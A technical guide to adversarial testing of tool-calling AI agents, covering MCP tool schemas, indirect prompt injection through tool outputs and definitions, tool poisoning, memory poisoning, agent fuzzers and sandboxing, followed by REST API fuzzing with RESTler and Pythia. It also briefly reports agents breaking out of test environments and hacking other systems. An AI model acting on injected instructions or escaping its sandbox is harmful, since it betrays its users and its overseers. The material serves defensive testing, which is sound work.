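# Adversarial Testing of AI Agents Through Tool Calls, Function Schemas and Typed Parameters

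## How tool-calling agents work and where adversarial input can enter

Adversarial testing of an AI agent means deliberately feeding it hostile or malformed input to find faults before an attacker does. An agent here is a language model running in a loop that lets it call tools and read their results. A tool is a software function that runs at the model's request, such as one that looks up the weather, reads a file or sends an email. Because an agent can act through tools, its mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's, such as deleting a file or emailing a private document to a stranger. Tools also give an attacker more places to introduce hostile input, because the model receives text from tools as well as from its user, and the tools receive values from the model. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, points to several critical vulnerabilities and to data leaks that have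 occurred in deployed agents.

### One tool call, step by step

Between the model and its tools sits a program called the orchestrator. The model itself runs nothing. It only emits a request, and other code carries the request out, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers who build on the company's Claude models. A weather tool serves as the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A call to it goes like this:

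1. The orchestrator sends the model the user's message along with a definition of each available tool. A tool definition contains a name (`get_weather`), a description in ordinary English, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the tool's parameters, their types and their limits.
2. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that gives the tool's name and its arguments. An argument is the value for one parameter: here, "New York" for `location`.
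3. The orchestrator parses the call, finds the matching function and runs it with those arguments.
4. The function returns a result (72°F, partly cloudy), and the orchestrator adds it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model writes its answer or makes another call, in which case the loop repeats from step 3.

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) defines a tool call as C = ⟨T, {a₁ = v₁, …, aₙ = vₙ}⟩, where T is the tool and each parameter aᵢ has the value vᵢ. The developer fixes the parameters in advance, but the model chooses the tool and the values at run time. The same request can therefore lead to different calls on different runs, so a single run without a failure is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

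Tool definitions reach the model as text. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, Anthropic's API includes them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement for OpenAI's models. A tool's description therefore appears alongside the developer's own instructions. Tool results are added to the same conversation, and in Anthropic's loop they arrive in a message with the user role. The model receives the tool's description and results but never its code, so it has no direct way to find out if the description is wrong.

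### What an input schema can and cannot check

Developers usually write input schemas in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing structured data. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPGuard*, print the core of the schema for MCP's own tool-call request:

```json
{
  "properties": {
    "name": {"type": "string"},
    "arguments": {"type": "object"}
  },
  "required": ["name"]
}
```

A request must have a `name`, which must be a string. It may also have `arguments`, which must be an object, meaning a set of named values. Arguments are optional because some tools take none. The schema fragment doesn't restrict what `arguments` contains. Each tool's own input schema does that, so every tool call must satisfy two schemas.

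Schemas can also restrict the values a parameter accepts within its type. An enumeration lists the permitted values. For example, Anthropic's version of the weather tool accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" as its unit. A range limits how large or small a number can be. MCP's `costPriority` field must be between 0 and 1, so 1001.0, an example from Sun and colleagues, breaks the schema even though it has the right type.

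A value that meets all such conditions is schema-valid. *JSON Schema*, a working draft of the standard (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), requires that validation depend only on the schema and the value itself. A schema can therefore restrict which characters a string contains, but a validator cannot check whether a file exists, whether this user may read it, or whether an email address belongs to the person the user had in mind. It also cannot determine who chose the value.

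Descriptions don't affect validation. They are annotations that a validator attaches to values it has already accepted. The draft also treats labels such as "date" or "URI" as annotations by default, and an implementation checks values against them only if it opts in. A tester therefore can't assume that a field labeled "URI" will reject other strings.

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a strict mode, which enforces the schema while the model generates its output. Without it, adherence is "best effort", in OpenAI's words. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers, where a model outside strict mode might supply the word "two" or the string "2". Anthropic's strict mode does not support minimum and maximum values or limits on string length, according to its *Structured outputs*. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries move these limits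 from the schema into the field's description, where the model can read them, but they are enforced only if the library or the developer's code also checks the response. Strict mode also applies only to what the model generates, so it does not check requests that another program sends directly to the tool.

### The Model Context Protocol

MCP appeared in November 2024 and gives agents and tools a common format. It has three parties. The host is the application the user works in, and it manages the connection to the model. The server is a program that offers tools. The host creates a client for each server to connect the two. The host and its clients do the work of the orchestrator in the loop above. Each client requests a list of tools from its server (`tools/list`), and the host shows the definitions to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the request to the server (`tools/call`).

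The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project (2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 servers in the company's own directory. Third parties write many MCP servers, so a host's developer often controls neither the tool definitions nor the code behind them.

Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, a server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into other servers, while the full conversation stays with the host. But the host also combines the results from all the servers in one context that the model reads as a whole, and isolating the servers from each other does not prevent this.

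The MCP specification sets stricter security requirements for servers than for clients. Servers must validate all tool inputs and sanitise their outputs. Clients "should" validate results before passing them to the model and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them to the server. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a client can conform to MCP without doing either.

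The protocol changed in July 2026, which matters when reading older test results. Before that, a client opened a session with a server, and every later request over the web carried the session's identifier. Each request is now self-contained. MCPGuard describes the session rules of the earlier design.

### Attacks, tests and how to tell a failure

Prompt injection is an attempt to steer a model with instructions that its user or developer would not approve. The adversary can put these instructions in the user's message (direct prompt injection) or in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's output (indirect prompt injection). In the indirect case, the user may have asked for something ordinary. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "user-driven" from "environment-driven" injection in its tests.

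Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out what a real attacker could achieve. Red-teamers may write their attacks by hand or generate them with software. Fuzzing is always automated. A program called a fuzzer tests another program with many generated or altered inputs, often made by altering starting inputs called seeds. A fuzzer also needs an oracle, the rule that decides whether a run revealed a fault. For conventional software, the oracle is often whether the program crashed. Crashes are easy to detect and clearly count as faults, but they are a poor oracle for agents because an agent's worst failures tend to look like successful runs.

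### Five entry points

Adversarial input can enter an agent through arguments, tool definitions, tool outputs, the protocol layer, and chains of calls.

The model supplies every argument, but the value may come from anywhere, including the user's message, a retrieved page or another tool's result. Ananto and colleagues therefore treat every schema-valid argument as potentially hostile. The harm a hostile value does depends on where the tool sends it. A sink is an operation that is dangerous if an adversary controls its input, such as running a command or opening a file. A string that reaches a sink deserves far more testing than one the tool only prints.

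A server's operator writes its tool definitions, and the model reads them even if it never calls the tools. Tool poisoning means putting adversarial content in a definition to steer the agent. MCP lets a server change its list of tools over time, so the model may read a different definition from the one a reviewer approved. MCP also requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional fields describing its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

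Tool outputs can contain text written by people with no connection to the user, such as the sender of an incoming email. Typed fields limit where that text can appear, but they don't exclude it entirely. One of MCP's example tools returns temperature and humidity as numbers and weather conditions as a string, and only the string could hold a written instruction. Error messages are another entry point, because MCP recommends that clients pass them to the model so that it can correct the call and try again.

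The protocol layer is the message format. The current version of MCP copies the tool's name into the header of a web request so that gateways can route or authorise the call without opening its body. Servers reject a request whose header and body disagree, because otherwise a gateway could approve one tool while the server ran another. As of the July version, tool schemas may also contain references to other schemas, so software that reads them must not fetch external references automatically and should limit both schema depth and validation time (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

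In a chain, one tool's output becomes another tool's argument. Wu and colleagues distinguish two forms of dependency. In a direct dependency, the model passes a field from one tool to the next, as when a search tool returns a web address and a download tool receives it. In an indirect dependency, the first tool writes data to a file, database or cache, and a later tool reads it. In their leading example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a script and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let code from a stranger's web page run on the user's machine.

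MCP now also uses chaining. To keep state between calls, a server returns an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes as an argument in later calls. The specification advises servers that authenticate callers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the identifier, because having it does not prove authorization.

### Why chat prompts alone miss faults

Ananto and colleagues give the example of a file-reading tool whose schema requires only that the `path` parameter be a string. The tool's description refers to a "file within the workspace", where the workspace is the folder that the agent may use. If a call supplies a path to a system file outside that folder, the call is still schema-valid because the path is a string. The orchestrator dispatches the call, the tool opens the file and returns normally, and no error appears. They call this a semantic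 security bug, in which the execution satisfies the tool's syntactic interface but violates a security property that its documentation implies.

A tester who works only through the chat box can easily miss this fault. The model has to send that particular path to trigger it, and may well decline or substitute a harmless one. The tester then records a pass even though the tool was never tested. A different model, or a retrieved document containing the same path, could still trigger the fault later. Even when the model does send the path, its reply may be an unremarkable summary of a file, so the tester has to check which file the tool opened. A fuzzer that watches for crashes can easily miss the fault too. Catching it takes an oracle built on the tool's description, and the fault is common enough to justify building one. Using checks of this kind, Ananto and colleagues found bugs, of this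 sort and others, in 343 of 3,405 tools.

Testing tools directly can show that a tool mishandles a value, but not whether an adversary could get the model to send that value. That takes a separate test with the model in the loop. Direct testing might also fail to flag the agent that went looking for a patch. In that case the search, the download and the script all ran as documented, and the danger becomes visible only when someone follows the stranger's text from one call to the next.

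## Choosing which fields to test and preparing a safe test environment

Ananto and colleagues ran all 123 tools of one MCP server, each with its own description, arguments and output. Few testers can examine that many fields in equal depth. Testers have to decide which values an adversary could plausibly reach, what would count as a failure, and how to run the test without harming anything real.

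### Who can influence each field

For each field, the tester traces the value back to its origin and notes who could have changed it on the way. This may be the user, a third party whose content the agent reads, the supplier of a tool, or nobody outside the organisation.

A tool's supplier controls its output as well as its definition. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to fix a bug and then check the fix with a security scanner from an outside MCP server. The scanner returns ordinary warnings at first and hostile instructions later, so a tester who looked only at its early output would have found nothing wrong.

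Some values come only from the people who deploy the agent. ToFu, the fuzzer that Ananto and colleagues built, takes the location of the permitted workspace from the deployment's configuration, not from the tool's description or the model. A field like this can be tested later if no tool can rewrite the configuration.

Many fields are subject to more than one influence. When an agent passes a web address from a search result to a download tool, the page's author may have chosen the address, the search tool's supplier returned it, and the model copied it. The tester should record all of these influences. It also helps to note how much freedom the field gives an adversary, since a free-form string allows far more values than a short list of permitted ones.

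Memory complicates this exercise, because a value that looks internal may have come from outside weeks earlier. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document retrieved during a routine search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session later. Chu found no benchmark that tests such attacks among the 116 papers surveyed. If an agent keeps memory between sessions, testers should therefore trace its stored values too, and shouldn't assume that a standard benchmark covers them.

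### Three published threat models

A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker controls and what the tester assumes. Three fuzzers for agents and their tools have quite different threat models. *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, presents AgentFuzz, which looks for taint-style vulnerabilities, flaws that let untrusted input reach a sink without adequate checks. VeriGrey looks for indirect prompt injection, and ToFu looks for tools that mishandle their arguments.

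| | AgentFuzz | VeriGrey | ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A malicious user, either remote or on the agent's own device | Someone who controls outside content or a tool | Anyone who can influence a schema-valid argument |
| Taken for granted | The agent and its developers are benign, and the machine is not compromised | The attacker cannot alter the agent itself | The orchestrator passes on tool definitions and calls faithfully |
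| What counts as a fault | A user's prompt leads to a dangerous operation at a known sink | Outside text leads the agent to carry out the attacker's task | A tool processes a value in a way that breaks a security property its documentation implies |
| What it leaves out | Hostile web pages, emails and tool suppliers | Malicious users, and memory that lasts between sessions | Whether the model would ever send the value, and faults in the orchestrator |

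The file-reading tool from the previous section shows how much these choices matter. If it opens a system file outside its workspace, ToFu counts that as a fault. AgentFuzz does so only if a user's prompt could make the model send the path and opening a file is on the list of sinks. For VeriGrey, it depends on what the attacker is trying to do. If the attacker wants to read a secret file and upload it, opening the file completes only part of the task.

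ToFu counts the widest range of arguments as hostile, because a tool can't determine where a value came from. But as with any direct test of a tool, a finding doesn't show that an attacker could exploit the fault through a particular agent.

AgentFuzz and VeriGrey both keep the model in the loop, but AgentFuzz only tests attacks by people who talk to the agent directly, while VeriGrey only tests attacks through content the agent reads, such as strangers' emails. Passing one test is little evidence that an agent can withstand the other kind of attack, so an agent on a public website that also browses the web needs both.

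Liu and colleagues' local attacker is a user who attacks software on the same device. The user can gain from this when the agent has more privileges than they do, because a malicious prompt can then make the agent do something that the user could not do alone.

None of the three models covers everything an agent might face. ToFu tests one tool call at a time, so it can miss faults that need a sequence of calls, and Ananto and colleagues leave multi-agent systems to future work. Fault counts from the three tools also can't be ranked against each other, because each measures something different.

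### How much the tester can see

Testers usually describe their access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. In conventional fuzzing, a black-box tester sees only a program's inputs and outputs. A grey-box tester adds a little recording code to the program and uses what it records to decide which inputs to alter next. A white-box tester can see the internals, such as the source code or, for a model, its parameters.

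Labels such as "black-box" and "grey-box" are less reliable for agents. Zhang and colleagues record the sequence of tools an agent calls and describe this as grey-box testing. Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *SIRAJ*, also read the agent's tool calls but describe their access as black-box. Liu and colleagues describe their method as grey-box even though it starts from the agent's source code. A reviewer should therefore ask for a list of what the tester could observe.

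The agent's final reply reveals the least about what the agent did, as the file-reading example showed. A record of tool calls adds the names, arguments and order of the calls. Zhang and colleagues use the order to measure coverage. Conventional fuzzers often use branch coverage, which tracks the paths a run takes through a program's code. Branch coverage works poorly for agents because an agent may run the same code whether the model calls a tool to read a file or to overwrite one, while the sequence of tools differs between the two cases.

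A record of calls still doesn't show what happens inside a tool. When ToFu can run a tool within its own Python process, it attaches recorders to sensitive operations such as opening files, starting programs and making network connections. For a file path, it works out the full locations of the file and the workspace, following any links, and checks whether the file is inside the workspace. This catches paths that look harmless as text but lead outside it.

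When ToFu can't see inside a tool, it checks whether the tool accepted a value that its documentation says it should reject. This is weaker evidence, since a tool can report success without having done anything dangerous. In Ananto and colleagues' experiments, removing the recorders reduced one run's candidate bugs in Python servers from 169 to 107, before any manual check. The count barely changed for JavaScript servers, where the recorders don't work.

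A tester with source code can plan tests before running anything. Liu and colleagues trace chains of function calls that end at a sink, then use records from each run to judge how close the prompt came to reaching that sink. Testers less often have access to the model's parameters. Zhou and colleagues call such access impractical for testing agents, and a tester who uses a commercial model through an API will not normally have it.

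Testers should also distinguish what they can see from what the attacker can see. A tester may watch every file operation while simulating an attacker who sees only a public web page. VeriGrey also lets the tester run the same user task any number of times and observe the tools each time, while an outside attacker may get far fewer attempts and less feedback. A successful VeriGrey test therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not how hard it would be for a real attacker to find.

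### Writing the test down in advance

Testers who decide what counts as a failure after seeing the results can easily convince themselves either that the agent failed or that it didn't. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this problem by writing a contract for each set of tests. The contract, a file that the test software reads, fixes the attacker's entry point, the fields the attacker may change, the information the attacker may see, the criterion for success and the judge that applies it.

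Their three contracts cover three benchmarks. AgentHazard tests coding agents through the user's messages. AgentDyn plants content in tool responses during shopping, software development and everyday tasks. DTap tests agents through both user messages and tool responses, using working services such as a customer database and a medical records simulator.

| | AgentHazard | AgentDyn | DTap |
|---|---|---|---|
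| Attacker surface | User's chat messages | Tool responses | User's messages, tool responses or records in a service |
| Permitted changes | 3–7 messages of up to 600 characters each | Up to five edits to tool responses | The user's message in direct tests; up to five edits to tool responses, or planted records, in indirect ones |
| Attacker may see | The harm category and the harmful request | The user's task, the attacker's goal, the tools and a snapshot of the environment | The task, the attacker's goal, the tools and the system prompt |
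| Only the evaluator sees | The benchmark's own version of the attack | The reference tool calls and the rule for checking success | The judge, the starting data, server secrets and the benchmark's own attack |
| Success criterion | The harmful behaviour defined for the category | The attacker's goal is reached | The attacker's goal is reached |
| Judge | A language model that reads the whole run | A program that compares the environment before and after | A program that inspects the services afterwards |

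For indirect attacks, Mao and colleagues also state the permitted change as a formula. Let *g* be the user's legitimate task, *d* the outside content that the agent will read, and σ the part of that content that the attacker may write. The test changes only that part:

(g, d) → (g, d[σ ← d̃])

Here d̃ is the attacker's text, and the arrow inside the brackets means that d̃ replaces σ. The task *g* is the same on both sides. If a tester also reworded the user's request, a failure might come from the new wording and would be weaker evidence about the effect of the planted content.

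Separating visible from hidden fields keeps the simulated attacker from reading the reference answers or the checking rule. With access to either, it could try to satisfy the judge without causing the harm being tested. Mao and colleagues enforce the separation with file permissions. They also pass the attack to the agent's container without saving it to disk, so the agent can't find it by looking through its files.

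Listing the fields also lets a reviewer check whether a paper is consistent. Mao and colleagues state in their general threat model that the agent's private instructions stay hidden from the attacker, yet the DTap contract lists the system prompt among the visible fields. The two passages may refer to different texts, but a reviewer would want to know whether they do, because an attack is easier when the attacker has read the system prompt.

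The judge has to match the tools that the agent can use. DTap's judge checks only the final state of the services. When the agent also had its usual shell and file tools, it tended to use those or ask the user a question, leaving the services unchanged. The judge then recorded a failed attack, just as it would for a refusal. Mao and colleagues removed about twenty built-in tools so that the agent had to act through the services. They kept those tools for AgentHazard, which tests for harm done by running commands and editing files.

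If the judge is a language model, a small edit to its instructions can change its verdicts. AgentHazard's judge gives a yes-or-no verdict and a harm score from 0 to 10, and an attack counts as successful only if the verdict is yes and the score is at least 7. The contract stores a digital fingerprint of the judge's instructions, and the software will not start if the instructions no longer match it.

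The plan should also include resource limits. Mao and colleagues allowed each attack 500,000 input tokens (the units of text that a model processes), 50,000 output tokens and 600 seconds. They excluded attempts that exceeded these limits from their comparison. A reviewer should ask how many attempts were excluded, because dropping them changes the total used to calculate the success rate.

### Choosing starting cases

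A contract defines a kind of test, but the tester still needs individual cases. Without guidance, people and models tend to write many versions of the same few ideas. The first stage of Zhou and colleagues' SIRAJ is designed to vary the cases by the resulting harm, the sequence of tools that leads to it, and whether the risk comes from the user or from the agent's environment.

SIRAJ starts from the agent's list of tools and a broad category of harm, such as leaking sensitive information. A language model first proposes specific outcomes that these tools could cause, such as leaking a password. It then writes test cases for each outcome one at a time. It receives the earlier cases and must produce one with a different tool sequence or a different condition in the environment. Each case contains the user's instruction, the content the agent will find, a label for the source of the risk and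 the expected sequence of tool calls. For example, an agent might leak a social security number because the user asks it to email one to a friend, or because a message in the inbox contains a request for it.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on 16 agents with four harm categories each. Each category had six outcomes with five cases per outcome, for a total of 1,920 cases. They measured coverage by counting the different tool sequences among the 30 cases for each agent and category.

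| Method | Different tool sequences, on average | Cases with a hostile environment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, an existing fixed benchmark | 5.8 | 36.1% |
| Cases written independently in one step | 15.6 | 53.5% |
| Outcomes first, then independent cases | 18.3 | 52.5% |
| SIRAJ: outcomes first, then cases that avoid earlier ones | 28.4 | 51.7% |

Showing the model its earlier cases produced most of the gain, raising the average from 18.3 to 28.4 out of a possible 30. Choosing outcomes first added much less. The gap between SIRAJ and Agent-SafetyBench looks larger than it is because that benchmark has only 429 cases. When Zhou and colleagues cut SIRAJ's set to the same size, its average fell to 6.6, not far above Agent-SafetyBench's 5.8. SIRAJ's main advantage over the fixed benchmark is that it can produce more cases without repeating itself.

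The evidence is weaker in the other two respects. About half of SIRAJ's cases had a hostile environment, roughly the same share as for the simpler methods. Zhou and colleagues report that SIRAJ produced about 2.5 times as many different outcomes as the baseline. In the main experiment, though, the target for SIRAJ was only six outcomes per category, while the one-step method's 30 cases contained 6.68 on average. The gain seems to depend on raising this target, which they tested up to 15.

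A model predicted the 28.4 sequences from reading the cases, so they measure planned rather than actual coverage. Zhou and colleagues compared the predictions with runs in which an agent had behaved unsafely. The agent completed the whole predicted sequence in 63.5% of those runs and came close in many of the rest. A tester who uses this method should still count the sequences that the agent actually runs, since agents can respond to a varied plan with only a few familiar behaviours.

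### Containing the test

These tests can damage the machine they run on. During Ananto and colleagues' fuzzing, four MCP servers affected the host. UltimateCoderMCP deleted files outside its workspace, obsidian-mcp followed a path out of the notes folder it was meant to stay in, tmux-mcp closed terminal sessions it did not own, and DesktopCommanderMCP started processes without limit. The arguments came from a fuzzer, so none of this required an attacker.

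Ananto and colleagues cite these incidents as a reason to run each fuzzer in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. Their sandbox made the main file system read-only and gave every run its own temporary folder. This protects files but doesn't stop a tool from closing someone else's session or filling the memory with new processes. Preventing those faults requires separating the test's processes from the host's and limiting the resources they can use.

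Mao and colleagues run each attack in a fresh container with two processor cores and 4 GB of memory, and force it to stop after 600 seconds. The container can't reach the host's access keys, and network rules control its outgoing connections. The agent acts without asking for human approval, because thousands of approval prompts would make automated testing impossible. This removes a safeguard that a real user might have, so the container has to confine the agent.

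Network limits matter because an agent may act well beyond the test machine. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026), an account of Bloomberg's reporting.

A container also doesn't protect what the tester puts inside it. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run code there may steal the agent's API key, which gives access to a paid model, or delete data from a connected database. A test environment should therefore contain no live credentials or real customer data. If the agent needs a model key to run, the tester can use a separate one with a low spending limit and cancel it afterwards.

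Removing credentials altogether limits what can be tested, because many tools do nothing until someone logs in. Of the 123 tools mentioned at the start of this section, all from a server for the Sitecore content system, only one returned a success. The others failed at login, and counting those failures as safe behaviour would be badly misleading. Test accounts solve much of this problem because they let a call get past the login and reach the code under test while exposing only invented data.

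DTap, for example, runs its services on the tester's own machine. Before every attack, a script clears them, loads the starting data and registers the accounts that the task needs. Without this reset, a record planted in one test could still be there in the next, and the tester might blame the wrong input for a failure.

Some testers use simulated tools instead of real services. The tools in Zhou and colleagues' experiments are Python functions with invented contents, which makes them easy to run and reset. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their setup doesn't fully reproduce the large codebases, websites and file stores that real agents work with. Testers can sensibly start with simulated tools, then use a local copy of the real service to check whether the same faults appear in the software people will use.

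## Generating test inputs from grammars and API schemas

Once a safe environment is in place, the tester needs inputs, usually far more than anyone would write by hand. Software testers worked on this problem long before agents existed. Their most useful methods here come from testing web services, because a tool call closely resembles a web service request. Both name an operation and supply arguments, and a published schema usually describes the allowed arguments.

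### Why random bytes rarely get past the parser

The simplest fuzzer sends random bytes. This works badly on a program that expects structured text, because the program first parses its input, checking the structure and splitting it into parts, and rejects malformed input at that step. For example, a web request to read something begins with GET and a space. A byte has 256 possible values, so four random bytes match those four characters about once in 4.3 billion (256⁴) attempts, and the rest of the request would still have to be right.

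A fuzzer can do better by altering a few bytes of a valid seed. *Pythia* (Atlidakis, Geambasu and colleagues, 2020) reports that this works well for simple binary formats such as images and audio. It works less well for programming languages, XML documents and requests to cloud services, where one misplaced character can make the input invalid.

Grammar-based fuzzing builds inputs from rules instead. A grammar consists of placeholders, literal pieces of text, rules that state what may replace each placeholder, and a placeholder to start from. The fuzzer applies the rules until only literal text remains. Here is a tiny grammar, cut down from the one that Atlidakis and colleagues use for web requests (a vertical bar separates alternatives):

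```
sequence → request sequence | request
request  → method path
method   → GET | POST
path     → /projects/ id | /projects/ id /repo/branches
id       → 1243
```

And here is how the fuzzer derives a request for the branches of project 1243:

```
sequence
→ request
→ method path
→ GET path
→ GET /projects/ id /repo/branches
→ GET /projects/1243/repo/branches
```

Every string this grammar produces is a well-formed web request, so the parser accepts it. The request can still fail because the grammar doesn't specify which projects exist. If project 1243 doesn't exist, the server returns a not-found error, and the code that lists branches never runs. To reach that code, a fuzzer needs identifiers that the service itself has issued.

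### How RESTler builds sequences of requests

Most web services offer a REST API, which other programs use to read, create, change and delete the data the service stores. *Testing RESTful APIs* (Golmohammadi, Zhang and Arcuri, 2022), a survey of 92 papers, gives the example of a GET request to `/employees/42`, which fetches employee number 42, and a POST request to `/employees`, which adds a new employee. The server answers with a status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s mean a problem with the request, and those in the 500s mean the server itself failed.

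Many services publish an OpenAPI (formerly Swagger) description, which lists every request with its parameters and possible responses. It defines data types with JSON Schema, the notation that most tool definitions also use.

*REST-ler* (Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk, 2018) introduced a fuzzer of the same name, now usually spelled RESTler, that generates tests from an API description. The paper's example is a small service for blog posts.

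| Request | Effect | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| GET `/posts` | Lists all posts | Nothing |
| POST `/posts` | Creates a post and returns its identifier | The text |
| GET `/posts/id` | Returns a post and its checksum | An identifier |
| PUT `/posts/id` | Updates a post | An identifier, the new text and the old text's checksum |
| DELETE `/posts/id` | Deletes a post | An identifier |

The checksum is a code that the service computes from a post's text. Atlidakis and colleagues planted a bug that makes the server fail when an update carries the correct checksum. Guessing a checksum is hopeless, so a fuzzer has to create a post, read it back to learn the checksum, and then send the update. RESTler gets there as follows:

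1. It reads the description and turns each request into a template, with fixed text and slots for values. The user supplies a short dictionary of values for each type, such as 0 and 1 for integers.
2. It infers dependencies. Creating a post returns an identifier that three other requests need, so the POST request is a producer and those three are consumers.
3. It sends each request that needs nothing from an earlier one, trying every combination of dictionary values.
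4. It keeps the sequences that end in a success code and drops the rest. If the server refuses request C after A and B, RESTler builds nothing further on that sequence.
5. It extends each surviving sequence with every request whose needs the sequence meets, filling in the identifiers that the server returned. It then sends the longer sequences and repeats steps 4 and 5 up to a maximum length.
6. It reports each response with status 500, "Internal Server Error", as a bug.

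Atlidakis and colleagues tested RESTler with parts of this procedure switched off, using sequences of up to three requests. Without the dependencies, it never ran more than 130 of the service's 189 lines of code and missed the planted bug. With dependencies but without learning from responses, it reached about 150 lines and found the bug, but needed more than 4,600 tests and 1,750 seconds. The full version matched that coverage and found the bug with fewer than 800 tests in 179 seconds.

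They also tested GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. Selecting a commit (a saved set of changes) takes at least three requests, because the user must first create a project and then add a commit to it. For GitLab's commit functions, single requests ran 498 lines of code beyond those that run at startup. Sequences of two requests raised this to 959 lines, and sequences of three to 1,453. Sequences of four added only 33 lines, while the number of tests rose from 483 to 7,300.

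Most of the GitLab bugs appeared when a sequence of requests put the service into a particular state and the final request supplied an unexpected value. One bug needed only two requests, the first to create a project and the second to post a commit with an empty branch name. GitLab's Ruby code passed the empty name to a library written in C, which raised an error that the Ruby code didn't handle.

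Many request sequences can trigger the same bug, so RESTler groups its reports. If the end of a failing sequence matches a shorter sequence that has already failed, RESTler puts both failures in the same group. This doesn't catch every duplicate. A single parsing fault in a shared library produced reports in many groups until Atlidakis and colleagues removed the dictionary value that triggered it.

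### How values and call orders multiply

A request with *k* slots and *v* possible values per slot has *vᵏ* combinations. With three values per slot, three slots give 27 combinations and ten give 59,049. Testers often cover every pair of values from any two slots instead, which takes only nine tests for three slots.

Testing requests in sequence multiplies the possibilities further. With *m* requests, *c* combinations for each and sequences of length *n*, there are (*m* × *c*)*ⁿ* possible sequences. Atlidakis and colleagues tested four of GitLab's commit requests, with an average of 17 combinations each. That makes 68 possible single requests, 4,624 sequences of two and more than 21 million sequences of four. By respecting dependencies and dropping refused sequences, RESTler had kept only 2,153 sequences of length four after five hours.

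The number of request sequences still grows too fast for a large service. RESTler's default search therefore adds each request to only one surviving sequence at each step, rather than to all of them. In five hours on GitLab's commit requests, this search reached sequences of 17 requests, while the full search reached sequences of four. The default search covered 1,482 lines of code, compared with 1,486 for the full search, and across the GitLab experiments it found every server error that the full search found. So a tester with limited time can skip most combinations and lose little, at least on a service like GitLab.

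Agents have the same problem. The 123 tools on the Sitecore server from the previous section allow 1,860,867 sequences of three calls, without counting the different arguments each call could take.

### Using code coverage to choose inputs

RESTler uses the same few values throughout a run. In *Pythia*, Atlidakis and colleagues found that it stopped reaching new code within 24 hours on most of the GitLab functions they tested. Their own fuzzer, also called Pythia, starts from RESTler's test cases and looks for new values to put in them.

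Pythia first parses each test case into a tree according to the grammar. A neural network trained on these trees learns which values usually appear in which positions. Pythia then slightly disturbs the network's internal representation of a test case and has the network reconstruct the test case from it. Where the reconstruction differs from the original, Pythia tries values from the reconstruction. Where the two agree, it tries values that the test case didn't contain. Both kinds of change also include a few random bytes. A monitor inside the service records which code each test runs, and Pythia keeps altering the tests that reached new code.

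Atlidakis and colleagues ran each method for another 24 hours on six groups of GitLab functions. RESTler reached no new lines of code. Pythia reached between 180 and 410 new lines per group, and changing random bytes in RESTler's test cases reached at least 100 in every group. Random byte changes can therefore help when the fuzzer starts from valid inputs and can make thousands of attempts, though following the grammar worked better.

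Pythia also found 29 new bugs in GitLab, Mastodon (social network software) and Spree (online shop software). Atlidakis and colleagues counted each distinct code path that ended in a server error as a bug, so the total may count the same underlying mistake more than once.

Pythia is limited because it never changes the order of requests. On GitLab's functions for issues, RESTler kept reaching new code for 32 hours. When Pythia started from only 12 or 24 hours of RESTler's test cases, it covered more code at first, but RESTler overtook it within hours by building longer sequences. The two fuzzers reached different code, so a thorough test needs both new values and new sequences.

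*WuppieFuzz* (Rooijakkers, Nijsten and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuzzer of the same name that builds its own seeds from an OpenAPI description by matching similar names. If creating a store returns an `id` and adding a pet requires a `store_id`, the fuzzer links the two requests. It puts the requests for each resource in order (create, read, update, delete) and then alters the sequences with 31 kinds of mutation. Of these, 22 come from a general fuzzing library and mostly change bytes. The other nine are specific to web services, and eight of them alter the sequence, for instance by swapping two requests or replacing a returned identifier with a random one. The fuzzer prioritizes inputs that reach new code.

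WuppieFuzz's published results are modest. Rooijakkers and colleagues tested it in ten-minute runs on Petstore, a small demonstration service. It triggered 17 to 20 of 58 responses, counting each combination of request and status code as one response. Access to the service's code coverage didn't raise this total, but runs with access needed only about a tenth as many requests. In a longer run, WuppieFuzz covered about 25% of the code almost at once, reached 27% within minutes and then made no progress for over two hours. The paper doesn't compare WuppieFuzz with other fuzzers.

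### Getting checks from the schema as well as inputs

RESTler detects a fault only when it receives a server error. Atlidakis and colleagues acknowledge that this misses vulnerabilities that status codes don't reveal, such as a response that exposes someone else's information. Property-based testing can catch more. The tester states a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates inputs to try to break it. For a function that sorts numbers, one rule is that no number in the result is larger than the next. When an input breaks the rule, the program usually "shrinks" it, searching for the smallest input that still breaks the rule, so that a person can see what went wrong.

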